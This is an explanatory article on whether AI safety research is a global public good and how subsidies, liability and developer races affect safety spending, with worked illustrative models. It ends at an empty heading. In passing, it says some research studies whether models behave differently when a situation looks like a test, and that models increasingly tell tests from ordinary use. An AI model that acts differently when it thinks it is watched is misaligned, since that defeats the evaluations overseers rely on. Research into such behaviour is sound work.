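# Subsidizing AI safety research as a global public good

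## What makes AI safety research a global public good

AI safety research is work meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment research, which aims to make systems pursue what their developers and users intend. AI companies, universities, charities and government institutes all do some of it. Policy researchers often describe its results as a public good, meaning that one party can use them without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily keep others from using them. Whoever pays for a public good captures only part of the benefit, so private spending tends to fall short of what the benefit would justify. Governments subsidize basic science for this reason, and proposals to subsidize AI safety research are based on the same reasoning.

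Some parts of AI safety research fit the description of a global public good much better than others, so the case for a subsidy depends on which parts it would fund.

### Safety research and capability research

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the developers' work into overlapping stages. Staff collect and filter an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips process this data for weeks or months to produce a base model. Post-training refines the base model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones. The company then adds a chat interface, tools and filters to turn the model into a product. It releases the product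 and monitors it in use. By early 2026, building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Capability research is work meant to make AI systems do more, or do it faster or more cheaply. One example is training a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Another is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one and get much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

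Safety research happens at the same stages, often in the same buildings. Some researchers filter training data to keep a model from learning information useful for making biological weapons. Others work on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal workings lead to a particular output. Still others study whether a model behaves differently when its situation looks like a test.

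Safety and capability are hard to separate in practice. People prefer competent answers, so a company that trains a model to give answers people prefer is also, to some extent, training a more competent model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured this overlap. The paper combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability into a single capability score for each model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. The paper then compared how models ranked on various safety benchmarks with how they ranked on capability. For MT-Bench, a conversation test then widely used to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 79%. The ability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench tracked general ability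 at least as well as a typical ability test did.

The models in that study are weak by the standards of late 2026, and some safety benchmarks showed little or no such correlation. But a funder who pays for higher scores on a benchmark that does correlate with capabilities may only get a more capable model. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing."

### Rivalry, excludability and externality

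Economists sort goods by whether they are rivalrous and whether they are excludable. A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. The table shows the four resulting kinds of good, with international examples from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

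| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
| Non-excludable | Common good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate |

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one deciding. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a real person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts. Externalities come from decisions, whereas rivalry and excludability are properties of a good. A good can therefore be entirely private even when the decision to use it harms or helps many other people. This distinction matters when asking what "AI safety" consists of.

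### Four things that go by the name of safety

A published training method, such as a way to filter dangerous biology out of training data, is about as close to a pure public good as anything in the field. Any number of developers can use it at once, and its inventor has little means of stopping them, except through patents. But using the method takes chips, money and skilled staff, which are rivalrous and excludable, so it may be out of reach for many developers even if the method itself is free.

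Suppose the company had kept the same recipe to itself. The recipe would still be non-rivalrous, since the company could go on using it even if a competitor learned it, though it would lose its advantage. But secrecy would make the recipe excludable, and therefore a club good with one member. Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including security and the protection of intellectual property, but Bengio and colleagues note that non-disclosure can also hide bad practice. Blomquist and colleagues expect such barriers to be temporary, because researchers in the field usually publish openly and ideas spread. That may be right over several years, but it is less reassuring if the risk arrives sooner. A government that subsidizes research inside companies without asking for publication could therefore end up paying for a private advantage instead of a public good.

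A safety evaluation consists of a test and a result. The test, meaning the questions and the scoring method, is knowledge that others can reuse, but it becomes less useful over time in a way that a training method does not. Once many models score near the top, it no longer separates them. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use. A developer that trains on published questions, deliberately or not, spoils them for everyone else, which is a mild form of rivalry. The result is information about one company's model. It is useful to regulators, customers and competitors, but the company decides how much of it they get. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed what leading developers disclosed. They found that companies rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards,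 used no standard methods, and often reported results too vaguely to guide policy.

Applying a known safeguard, unlike research, does not produce knowledge. A developer that filters every output, or delays a release for another month of testing, uses its own computing power and time on its own product, which does nothing for a competitor's model. Some of the benefit comes back to the company through customers who want a reliable product, and the rest goes to people with no connection to the company.

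Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $10 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm, of which $4 million would have fallen on the company itself in lost business and legal claims. Installing it would make society as a whole $40 million better off but the company $6 million worse off, so the company has a financial reason not to install it.

Markets do not always underinvest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The model provider may invest too little because it is not fully paid for the value its safety work creates further down the chain. This provider corresponds to the frontier developer, where most of the severe risks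 would originate.

Liability law probably closes only part of the gap. In the basic economic model that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) starts from, a firm can lose no more than its assets, however large the accident. Governments also cannot credibly promise to withhold relief after a disaster, which further weakens the motive for care. But a firm may take more care than is efficient if it stands to lose its future profits as well as its assets, and fears ruin from an accident more than ruin from poor sales. For a company racing to establish a new product, poor sales seem more likely to be the greater fear.

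Knowledge about AI safety is close to a public good, but using it is a private choice that affects others. The eventual public good is a lower risk of catastrophe, from which nobody can be excluded. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described reductions in threats to humanity's survival as global public goods that the market may undersupply. Research grants can produce better or cheaper safeguards, but developers still decide whether to install them.

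### What "global" adds

A country usually funds public goods, such as an army or a flood barrier, by taxing the people they protect, including those who would rather not contribute. Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, points out that this doesn't work between countries, because no world government exists to legislate and enforce. A state that pays for safety research protects people in every other state but cannot tax them for it.

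How much this matters depends on how individual efforts combine. Wulfsohn borrows a classification from the economist Scott Barrett. Some global goods depend on the single best effort. If one country can deflect an asteroid, for example, every country is safe. Others depend on the weakest effort (eradicating a disease), on everyone's total effort (protecting the climate), or on countries holding back (not using nuclear weapons). Barrett puts knowledge in the single-best-effort group, and Wulfsohn puts the technical problem of making very advanced AI safe there too. This is fairly encouraging, because one rich country may find the discovery worth its whole cost and pay for it alone. Getting countries to hold back in a race is harder, because each gains by going ahead and enforcement is difficult.

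Wulfsohn assumed that governments would lead AI development, but companies lead it now, so the incentives of states are only some of those that matter. The classification still helps distinguish knowledge from its use. One laboratory's discovery can benefit the whole world, but a safeguard may leave much of the danger in place if one developer does not apply it.

### The label and its limits

Blomquist and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to work out what follows from calling AI safety a global public good. They compare AI with climate, peace and pandemic prevention, and find that people use the phrase to mean different things. Scientists from China and the West who met in Venice in September 2024 meant safety protocols and verification methods, and recommended funds for independent research. The signatories of the Manhattan Declaration, later that month, meant scientific understanding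 of AI. In a Chinese report released in Shanghai in July 2024, it meant the capacity to govern.

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the good itself, safe and controllable AI, from the tools that help provide it. The tools can be excludable or rivalrous even if the good is neither. They attribute the undersupply of safety to ordinary free-riding. Each company or state can enjoy the safety that others pay for, so each has a reason to contribute less.

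Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge problems with calling AI safety research a global public good. Safety and capability research overlap, so a state that shares its safety advances may also help a competitor build more capable systems. They think some safety work, such as monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms, can be cleanly separated from capability work, but technical alignment research and methods for overseeing very capable systems cannot. They also worry that safety requirements written by a few rich countries could unfairly slow development in poorer ones that had no part in creating the risk. Companies might also invest less in safety if everyone expects them to pay for the research and give away the results.

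They also worry about responsibility. A handful of firms and governments create most of the risk, and treating the problem as everyone's can easily leave no one in particular responsible for it. This is a serious objection to calling all of AI safety a global public good, but a much weaker one to subsidizing published knowledge, because a subsidy doesn't excuse any developer from its responsibilities. The paper is conceptual, ends with a research agenda, and doesn't estimate the shortfall in spending.

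### The instruments

Policymakers and economists have proposed several ways to close the shortfall. With a grant, a government or foundation pays researchers directly. A developer subsidy, such as a tax credit, lowers the cost of safety research that an AI company does itself. A prize goes to whoever delivers a specified result. A tax on capability development makes the activity that creates the risk more expensive. A compulsory share is a legal requirement that developers devote a fraction of their computing power or budget to safety. An international fund pools contributions from several countries.

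Grants and research subsidies are push funding, in which the funder pays for work before anyone knows the result and so bears the risk of failure. Prizes and advance purchase commitments are pull funding, in which the funder promises money for a result and pays only on delivery, so the researcher bears the risk. In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer agrees to pay for a product that does not yet exist. Taxes and compulsory shares are neither push nor pull funding, because the developer pays.

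### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Several of these proposals rest on an older idea, differential technological development. Bostrom argued in 2002 that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For example, vaccines should be developed before engineered pathogens.

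In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom tied the idea to research budgets. *Differential technological development*, an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the relevant passages. Bostrom wrote that even if every feasible technology is eventually developed, it matters when and by whom, and governments can influence both by "turning funding spigots on or off". He also described how a country might knowingly fund a technology that brings it a small benefit but does a larger harm to the whole world. If another country would develop the technology anyway, the harm would happen regardless, so even a fairly altruistic government might decide to take the benefit.

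*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. It identifies three kinds of technology worth advancing early. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a fossil-fuel power plant; defensive technologies protect people against it; and substitutes replace it, as low-emission energy replaces fossil fuels. Most AI safety research is of the first kind. The approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and the paper concludes that both are sometimes possible.

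Foresight is the weaker of the two. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, observes that informed people disagree about which technologies are protective, and that each side often thinks the answer is obvious. A missile shield, for example, defends its owner but also lets them strike first with less fear of retaliation. Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies to speed up, because it might help control the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen doubts that many people would now call such work protective, and recommends that independent evaluators from varied backgrounds keep reassessing any funding for work described as protective.

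## Why developers spend too little on knowledge their rivals can use

A catastrophe would probably destroy an AI developer's business, so the developer would pay for some safety research even without a law or a subsidy. But it can also free-ride on what its rivals spend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of security: a company gains when its competitors improve theirs, but would rather avoid the expense itself. Nobody knows how large the resulting shortfall in spending is, but a simple model shows what it depends on.

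### A model of voluntary spending

Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe is

p(S) = p0 · exp(−S/k)

where S is the total that all developers spend on safety, p0 is the risk if they spend nothing, and k measures how expensive it is to reduce the risk. Each additional k dollars removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. Every developer would lose V in a catastrophe. Nobody gains by being first, so the model leaves out any race.

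One more dollar of spending lowers the probability by p(S)/k, which is worth V · p(S)/k to the developer that spends it. The developer keeps spending while this is more than a dollar, and stops when

V · (p0/k) · exp(−S/k) = 1.

Total spending is then k · ln(V · p0/k), and the remaining risk is k/V.

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Let p0 be 10%, k $10 billion and V $500 billion, which might be the whole value of a large developer. Then V · p0/k is 5, the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, and developers spend about $16 billion in total, which reduces the risk from 10% to 2%.

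In this calculation, total spending does not depend on the number of developers. A single developer would spend $16 billion, four identical ones might spend $4 billion each, and sixteen might spend $1 billion each. Hal Varian proved the same result in *System Reliability and Free Riding* for computer systems whose reliability depends on the combined effort of the people who run them. As identical people join the group, their total effort stays constant, while the effort that would be best for the group rises.

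Developers acting jointly would take into account the losses to all of them, and society would take into account the losses to everyone. The table assumes that there are four developers and that society has $100 trillion at stake.

| Who decides | Loss they take into account | Total spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer separately | $500 billion | about $16 billion | 2% |
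| Four developers jointly | $2 trillion | about $30 billion | 0.5% |
| Society as a whole | $100 trillion | about $69 billion | 0.01% |

Developers acting separately spend about $53 billion less than society would. If the four cooperated, they would close only $14 billion of that gap. The other $39 billion would remain because most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in any developer's budget. When the developers stop spending, another dollar would be worth $1 to the developer that spends it and $200 to society, so a subsidy would have to cover 99.5% of the cost to close the whole gap. Because developers care only about total spending, they would respond to a modest outside grant by cutting their own spending by the same amount.

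If the starting risk were 20% and everyone knew it, each row of the table would show about $7 billion more spending and the same remaining risk. The results depend much more on the cost of safety. If k were $50 billion instead of $10 billion, separate developers would spend nothing and the risk would stay at 10%, although society would want to spend about $265 billion. Even with k at $10 billion, developers would spend nothing if they wrongly believed the starting risk was 2%.

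Adding developers leaves total spending unchanged only if each new developer has as much to lose as the existing ones. If eight developers shared the $2 trillion instead of four, each would have $250 billion at stake, and total spending would fall to about $9 billion. With twenty developers, it would fall to zero.

### When a rival's use is a cost

In the model, a developer doesn't mind its competitors using its research. This assumption is reasonable for knowledge that only prevents catastrophes, since every developer wants the others to avoid one, but less so for safety research that also improves a product, because competitors can use it to win customers.

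*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examines 800,000 scientific publications by companies from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when their own inventions drew on it, and less when their rivals' inventions did. The data cover corporate science in general, not AI safety, but the incentive should be much the same for any safety method with commercial value.

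Developers probably underinvest most in exploratory safety research, which looks for fundamentally different ways of building safe systems. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, distinguishes this research from refining established methods, such as training models on human ratings of their answers. Companies have refined that method extensively, and their products depend on it. A company must pay for exploratory research up front, and much of the benefit goes to other companies. Trout infers that such research is in short supply but doesn't measure the shortage.

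### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

The model assumes that a dollar of safety spending does the same good whoever spends it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods don't work this way. Barrett later drew on similar distinctions to classify global goods by best, weakest and total effort.

If only the best effort counts, one developer in the example spends $16 billion and the other three spend nothing. Each developer would prefer to be one of those spending nothing. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, argues that leaders of countries likewise would rather another capable country paid for a good, even when it is worth its full cost to a single country. If one of the four developers had $1 trillion at stake instead of $500 billion, it would spend about $23 billion and the rest could safely spend nothing.

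Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision tends to be worse when a public good depends on the single best effort than when it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. In Varian's model the two cases have the same outcome, because effort has a constant cost per unit and whoever has the most to gain relative to that cost does all the work.

If only the weakest effort counts, a developer gains nothing by spending more than the others. Each of the four developers would match the others up to $16 billion, so together they could spend $64 billion and reach the same 2% risk, but they could also get stuck at any lower level, including zero. If one developer had only $150 billion at stake, it would stop at about $4 billion, and so would the others, leaving the risk near 7%.

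Identical developers have no reason to free ride in this case, since each one's neglect would put its own business at risk. Varian shows that the best outcome they can reach by choosing separately is also the one they would choose as a group. But their spending may still be too little for society, which would want each of the four to spend about $55 billion with $100 trillion at stake.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people who chose their contributions one after another. As predicted, free riding was least common when the weakest contribution counted and most common when the best one did. Harrison and Hirshleifer also observe that people generally free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. Company boards answer to shareholders, so they may be less generous than participants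 in an experiment.

AI safety contains all three kinds of good:

- **Best effort:** Once someone has published a method for aligning very capable systems, a second discovery of it adds little. Wulfsohn expected that governments would make a substantial attempt at this problem if they were not racing one another.
- **Total effort:** Searching for ways in which models fail, building tests and working out what happens inside a model are mostly cumulative. Many teams each find a part of the answer, provided they publish what they find.
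- **Weakest effort:** Applying safeguards and guarding a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone who steals the model needs in order to run it, often depend on the least careful developer. Barrett puts securing nuclear materials in this group.

Few public goods depend entirely on the weakest contributor's effort. Disease eradication does, but Anomaly notes that the world could limit climate change without Monaco's help. Similarly, a careless developer with a weak model may add little danger. The weakest effort matters among developers whose models could cause a catastrophe, and that group grows as the cost of building a given capability falls.

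Good intentions don't remove the problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the "unilateralist's curse," in which several developers judge independently whether a system is safe to release, and the most optimistic one decides for all of them. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one makes a disastrous mistake, even if all of them are altruistic.

The distinction also affects whether a leading developer should act first and in public. When the outcome depends on the weakest effort, Varian finds that the others match whoever moves first, and the group reaches the best level it could have reached voluntarily. When the outcome depends on total effort, moving first can make things worse, because the first mover can commit to doing little and leave the work to others. An early public commitment to a safeguard may therefore lead competitors to match it, while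 an early commitment to a small research budget may just leave more of the research for them to fund.

### What customers pay for

Developers also sell products, and customers will pay for reliable ones. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures to set themselves apart from competitors. The commercial pressure to fix everyday faults can be strong.

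Tsoy's supply-chain model shows how this pressure works. The competing firms that buy access to the provider's language model might be travel agencies that use it to answer customers. It lowers their costs but sometimes misbehaves, for instance by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency then pays in fines or lost reputation. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every firm.
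2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much additional safety training to do on its own copy.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and compete for customers.

More safety training makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its competitors. That business is a gain for the firm but only a transfer within the industry, so the firms invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit. In Tsoy's formulas, with four firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, a reduction in one firm's accident costs is worth twice as much to that firm as to the industry.

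The provider bears no accident costs and earns from safety only through the fees it bargains for, so it may invest much too little. Suppose the provider gets half of the gain, the firms pay by subscription and do some safety training of their own, and the benefit of the provider's training to each firm grows with the square root of the amount. The provider then does a quarter of the training that would maximize industry profit. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate separately and so have no way to do it.

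More competition also lowers profits, and firms with thin profits gain less from preventing accidents. Over some ranges, adding firms or making their products more alike therefore reduces the total amount of safety training.

Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards never reduce total investment as long as everyone stays in the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) had earlier found that they can. In its model, a weak standard that applies only to the firm adapting an AI system for a particular use can leave the system less safe than no standard would. Suitable standards for both the developer and the adapting firm improve both safety and performance. The earlier model has only one adapting firm and uses different assumptions about costs and bargaining. The disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on either result.

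Tsoy's model covers ordinary accidents, which are frequent enough to affect firms' costs and so lead them to invest. It explicitly excludes catastrophes. A customer can notice that a chatbot invents facts, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points to public benchmarks and reviews that make such faults fairly easy to compare. But business customers already struggle to foresee what a widely deployed system might do. No customer can tell from ordinary use whether a model has a 1% or a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and most of the victims would not be customers.

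Expert opinion is consistent with this. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety research to be given more or much more priority. When the question also listed everyday problems, such as biased decisions, as examples of safety research, about as many wanted an increase, but fewer said "much more".

### Liability and reputation

Liability law could in principle close the gap by raising V, the amount a developer loses. Varian shows that when safety depends on total effort, a fine equal to everyone else's losses, charged to whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, produces the socially best level of effort. When safety depends on the weakest effort, that rule is not always enough. Courts would have to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it.

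In the example, the fine would have to raise a developer's loss from $500 billion to $100 trillion. No company could pay that, and if V is already the company's whole value, the threat of a lawsuit has no effect. Liability works much better for accidents a company would survive. Even then, it matters how the law assigns liability. Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider leaves safety investment unchanged, because the provider charges higher fees.

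Insurers could in theory reward careful developers with lower premiums. *Operational Agency* reports that insurers struggle to price AI risks because the systems are opaque and unpredictable. Several companies now sell AI insurance, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that as of late 2025 their products covered only small and medium-sized product accidents.

Reputation is partly shared across an industry, which makes it a public good among competitors. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, American nuclear companies realized that one operator's carelessness could ruin them all. They founded an institute that inspects every member's plants, does research and grades operators. An insurer owned by the companies it insures requires them to join the institute and uses its inspections to help set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually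 successful case of self-regulation, but it came after the accident, and government regulators who could revoke licenses backed it.

Trout suggests that a similar insurer for frontier AI developers, which governments would have to make compulsory, could also pool their safety research. In the illustrative model, full cooperation of this kind would raise spending from $16 billion to $30 billion, still less than half of what society would choose.

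## How a race between developers adds to the problem

Even if governments funded all the safety research the world could use and published every result, developers would still have to pay to apply it, and the resulting systems might refuse more customer requests. The safety-performance tradeoff is the extent to which making a system more capable makes it harder or more expensive to keep safe. This tradeoff matters most in a race, where developers gain by reaching a level of capability before their rivals. A developer in a race may lower its chance of winning by using a safety method, even if the method itself is free.

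### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the first formal statement of this problem. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

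A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. The team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster, but only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at

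s = μ/(e·n),

or at complete safety if μ is at least e·n. With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk disappears with two teams and falls to 60% with five. Nobody has measured μ or e for real developers, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and don't forecast anything.

In a small extension of the model, a freely published safety method doesn't change the level of safety teams choose if they lose as much ground by using it as they would have without it. If the method halves the ground they lose, the effect is the same as doubling μ, and the risk with five hostile teams falls from 80% to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues make the related recommendation to direct research toward approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. This gives funders a reason to prefer safeguards that take little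 time and barely reduce performance, even over somewhat more effective ones that developers would be tempted to skip.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if each team knows both. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modeled races between states for a dangerous military technology and found that public information can be less risky than private information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, which can outweigh the extra danger when states learn they are close. The case for keeping developers ignorant of one another's progress is therefore weak.

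### More firms and more resources

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team loses some of its lead by taking safety precautions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model safety as a budget decision. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

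When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they put more of the total into speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the probability of catastrophe if someone builds it goes up. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative even for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, published by the public policy school where two of the three economists work, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

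Suppose, for illustration, that four developers would each lose $500 billion in a catastrophe, that the winner of the race would gain $500 billion if there were no catastrophe, and that the risk is 40% whether or not any one of them takes part. A developer that races has an expected loss of $125 billion, which is a $200 billion expected loss from catastrophe less a $75 billion expected gain from a one-in-four chance of winning and a 60% chance of no catastrophe. If it drops out while the others continue, it expects to lose the full $200 billion. Each developer therefore does better by racing, even though all four would be better off if nobody raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different kind of model, based on the timing of investments, and finds a similar range of conditions, which it calls the "suicide region."

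Giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the conditional risk depends on the number of firms. It lowers that risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend some of the money on safety, and raises it when there are more.

This is a serious problem for subsidies not tied to safety. A general research tax credit, cheap government computing power or an unconditional grant gives every recipient more resources. In a race with many competitors, the public would be paying for AGI to arrive sooner and be more dangerous. With few competitors, the same subsidy might make AGI safer but would leave less time to prepare for it. Which case applies depends on how much firms value winning and how dangerous they think AGI is, and governments can't observe either directly.

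A grant labeled "for safety" may not increase total safety spending, because developers can cut their own safety spending in response, as they do in the model of voluntary spending. In a race, they can spend the savings on speed. A developer that already spends $1 billion a year on safety research and receives a $400 million safety grant can move $400 million of its own money into training larger models. The result is the same as if the grant had been unconditional. To change the balance between speed and safety, a subsidy has to pay for safety work the developer would not otherwise have done, or reduce the cost of each additional unit of safety work.

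Economists disagree about whether more competitors always make a race worse. In Polborn (2025), an earlier model by one of the same three economists, having at least two competitors creates the danger, and additional ones make everyone less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. In all of these models, going from one competitor to two creates danger, but they give much less reason for confidence about the effect of going from four to five.

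### Three developers sharing one risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster developers might go in a race than they would jointly choose to. The model covers a "takeoff period," from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers divide their compute (chips, data centers and electricity) among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, capability research gets 50%, safety research 5% and customers 45%.

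Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not yet happened. The hazard adds up to a total H over the period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). The hazard comes partly from using a capable system and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both parts. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. Slowing down gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also means more months with each dangerous system.

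If any of the three developers causes a catastrophe, all three lose their value. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. By the same formula, if a developer level with its two rivals delayed by one month, its chance of winning would fall from 33.3% to about 31.7%. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, the delay would cost the developer about $16 billion in expected value. Giving it a safety method for free would not make up for that loss.

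A racing developer accepts one more month of delay only if

V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π,

where V is the amount by which the month would reduce H, N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In Gan's baseline, N is 3, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is one half, so the month must reduce H by about 0.083. If the three chose a single pace together, they would accept any month that reduced H by at least r, or 0.0025, which is about one thirty-third as much.

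The difference has two causes. Each developer takes into account only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and each hopes to win the prize ahead of the others. If they acted jointly, they would take all of the hazard into account, and one of them would win the prize however fast they went.

The table gives Gan's results, all of which assume a 75% probability of catastrophe if three developers race at full speed.

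| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
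| Common rule with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule comes close to stopping capability research. Systems still improve under it because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months.

The 75% figure is an assumption that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats as the upper end of a range. If the figure is 25% instead, racing still takes 18 months, and the common rule would cut the risk from 25% to 3.8%. The race then adds about 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The contest for the prize also accounts for a smaller share of the added risk, 44% instead of 65%, averaged over the two orders in which the two causes can be removed.

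Gan also assumes the speed of the race, setting κ, the strength of the contest, so that three competing developers choose to put half their compute into capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if developers race, but doesn't test whether they do. When the assumed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ produces that speed. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites are 5% to 10%, so the model can't explain a race at that speed if the typical researcher is right about the risk.

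### How much safety research helps during a race

Gan also uses the model to directly test adding safety research without slowing anyone down. In the 75% case, requiring every developer to use 25% of its compute for safety, five times the baseline, lowers the risk only from 75.0% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk falls to 4.1%. Developers respond to the requirement by putting all of the remaining 75% into capability research and leaving none for customers, because they earn nothing from customers during the model's takeoff period. Real developers need that income, so they would probably not go so far.

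Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it produced twice as much knowledge and developers kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to about 32%. But developers would race faster, because each month of delay would prevent less harm, and the risk would end up at 44%. Across the improvements that Gan tried, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. A subsidy that greatly improved safety research would therefore still be valuable during a race, though it would leave far more danger than a slower pace would.

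One developer's restraint also reduces the risk by less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the jointly chosen pace, the other two cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 35%. The risk then falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, since in their model competitors respond to a credible commitment by slowing down as well. Gan finds that competitors' response depends on the size of the prize relative to what every surviving developer keeps, and that they may even speed up when the prize is small.

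Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, such an agreement can reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up.

Publishing capability findings has a different effect from publishing safety findings. If every developer released its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace they would choose jointly. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and their releases also help foreign competitors. The model's result is therefore useful as a benchmark, but it is a poor reason to publish all capability findings.

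### When competitors might hold back

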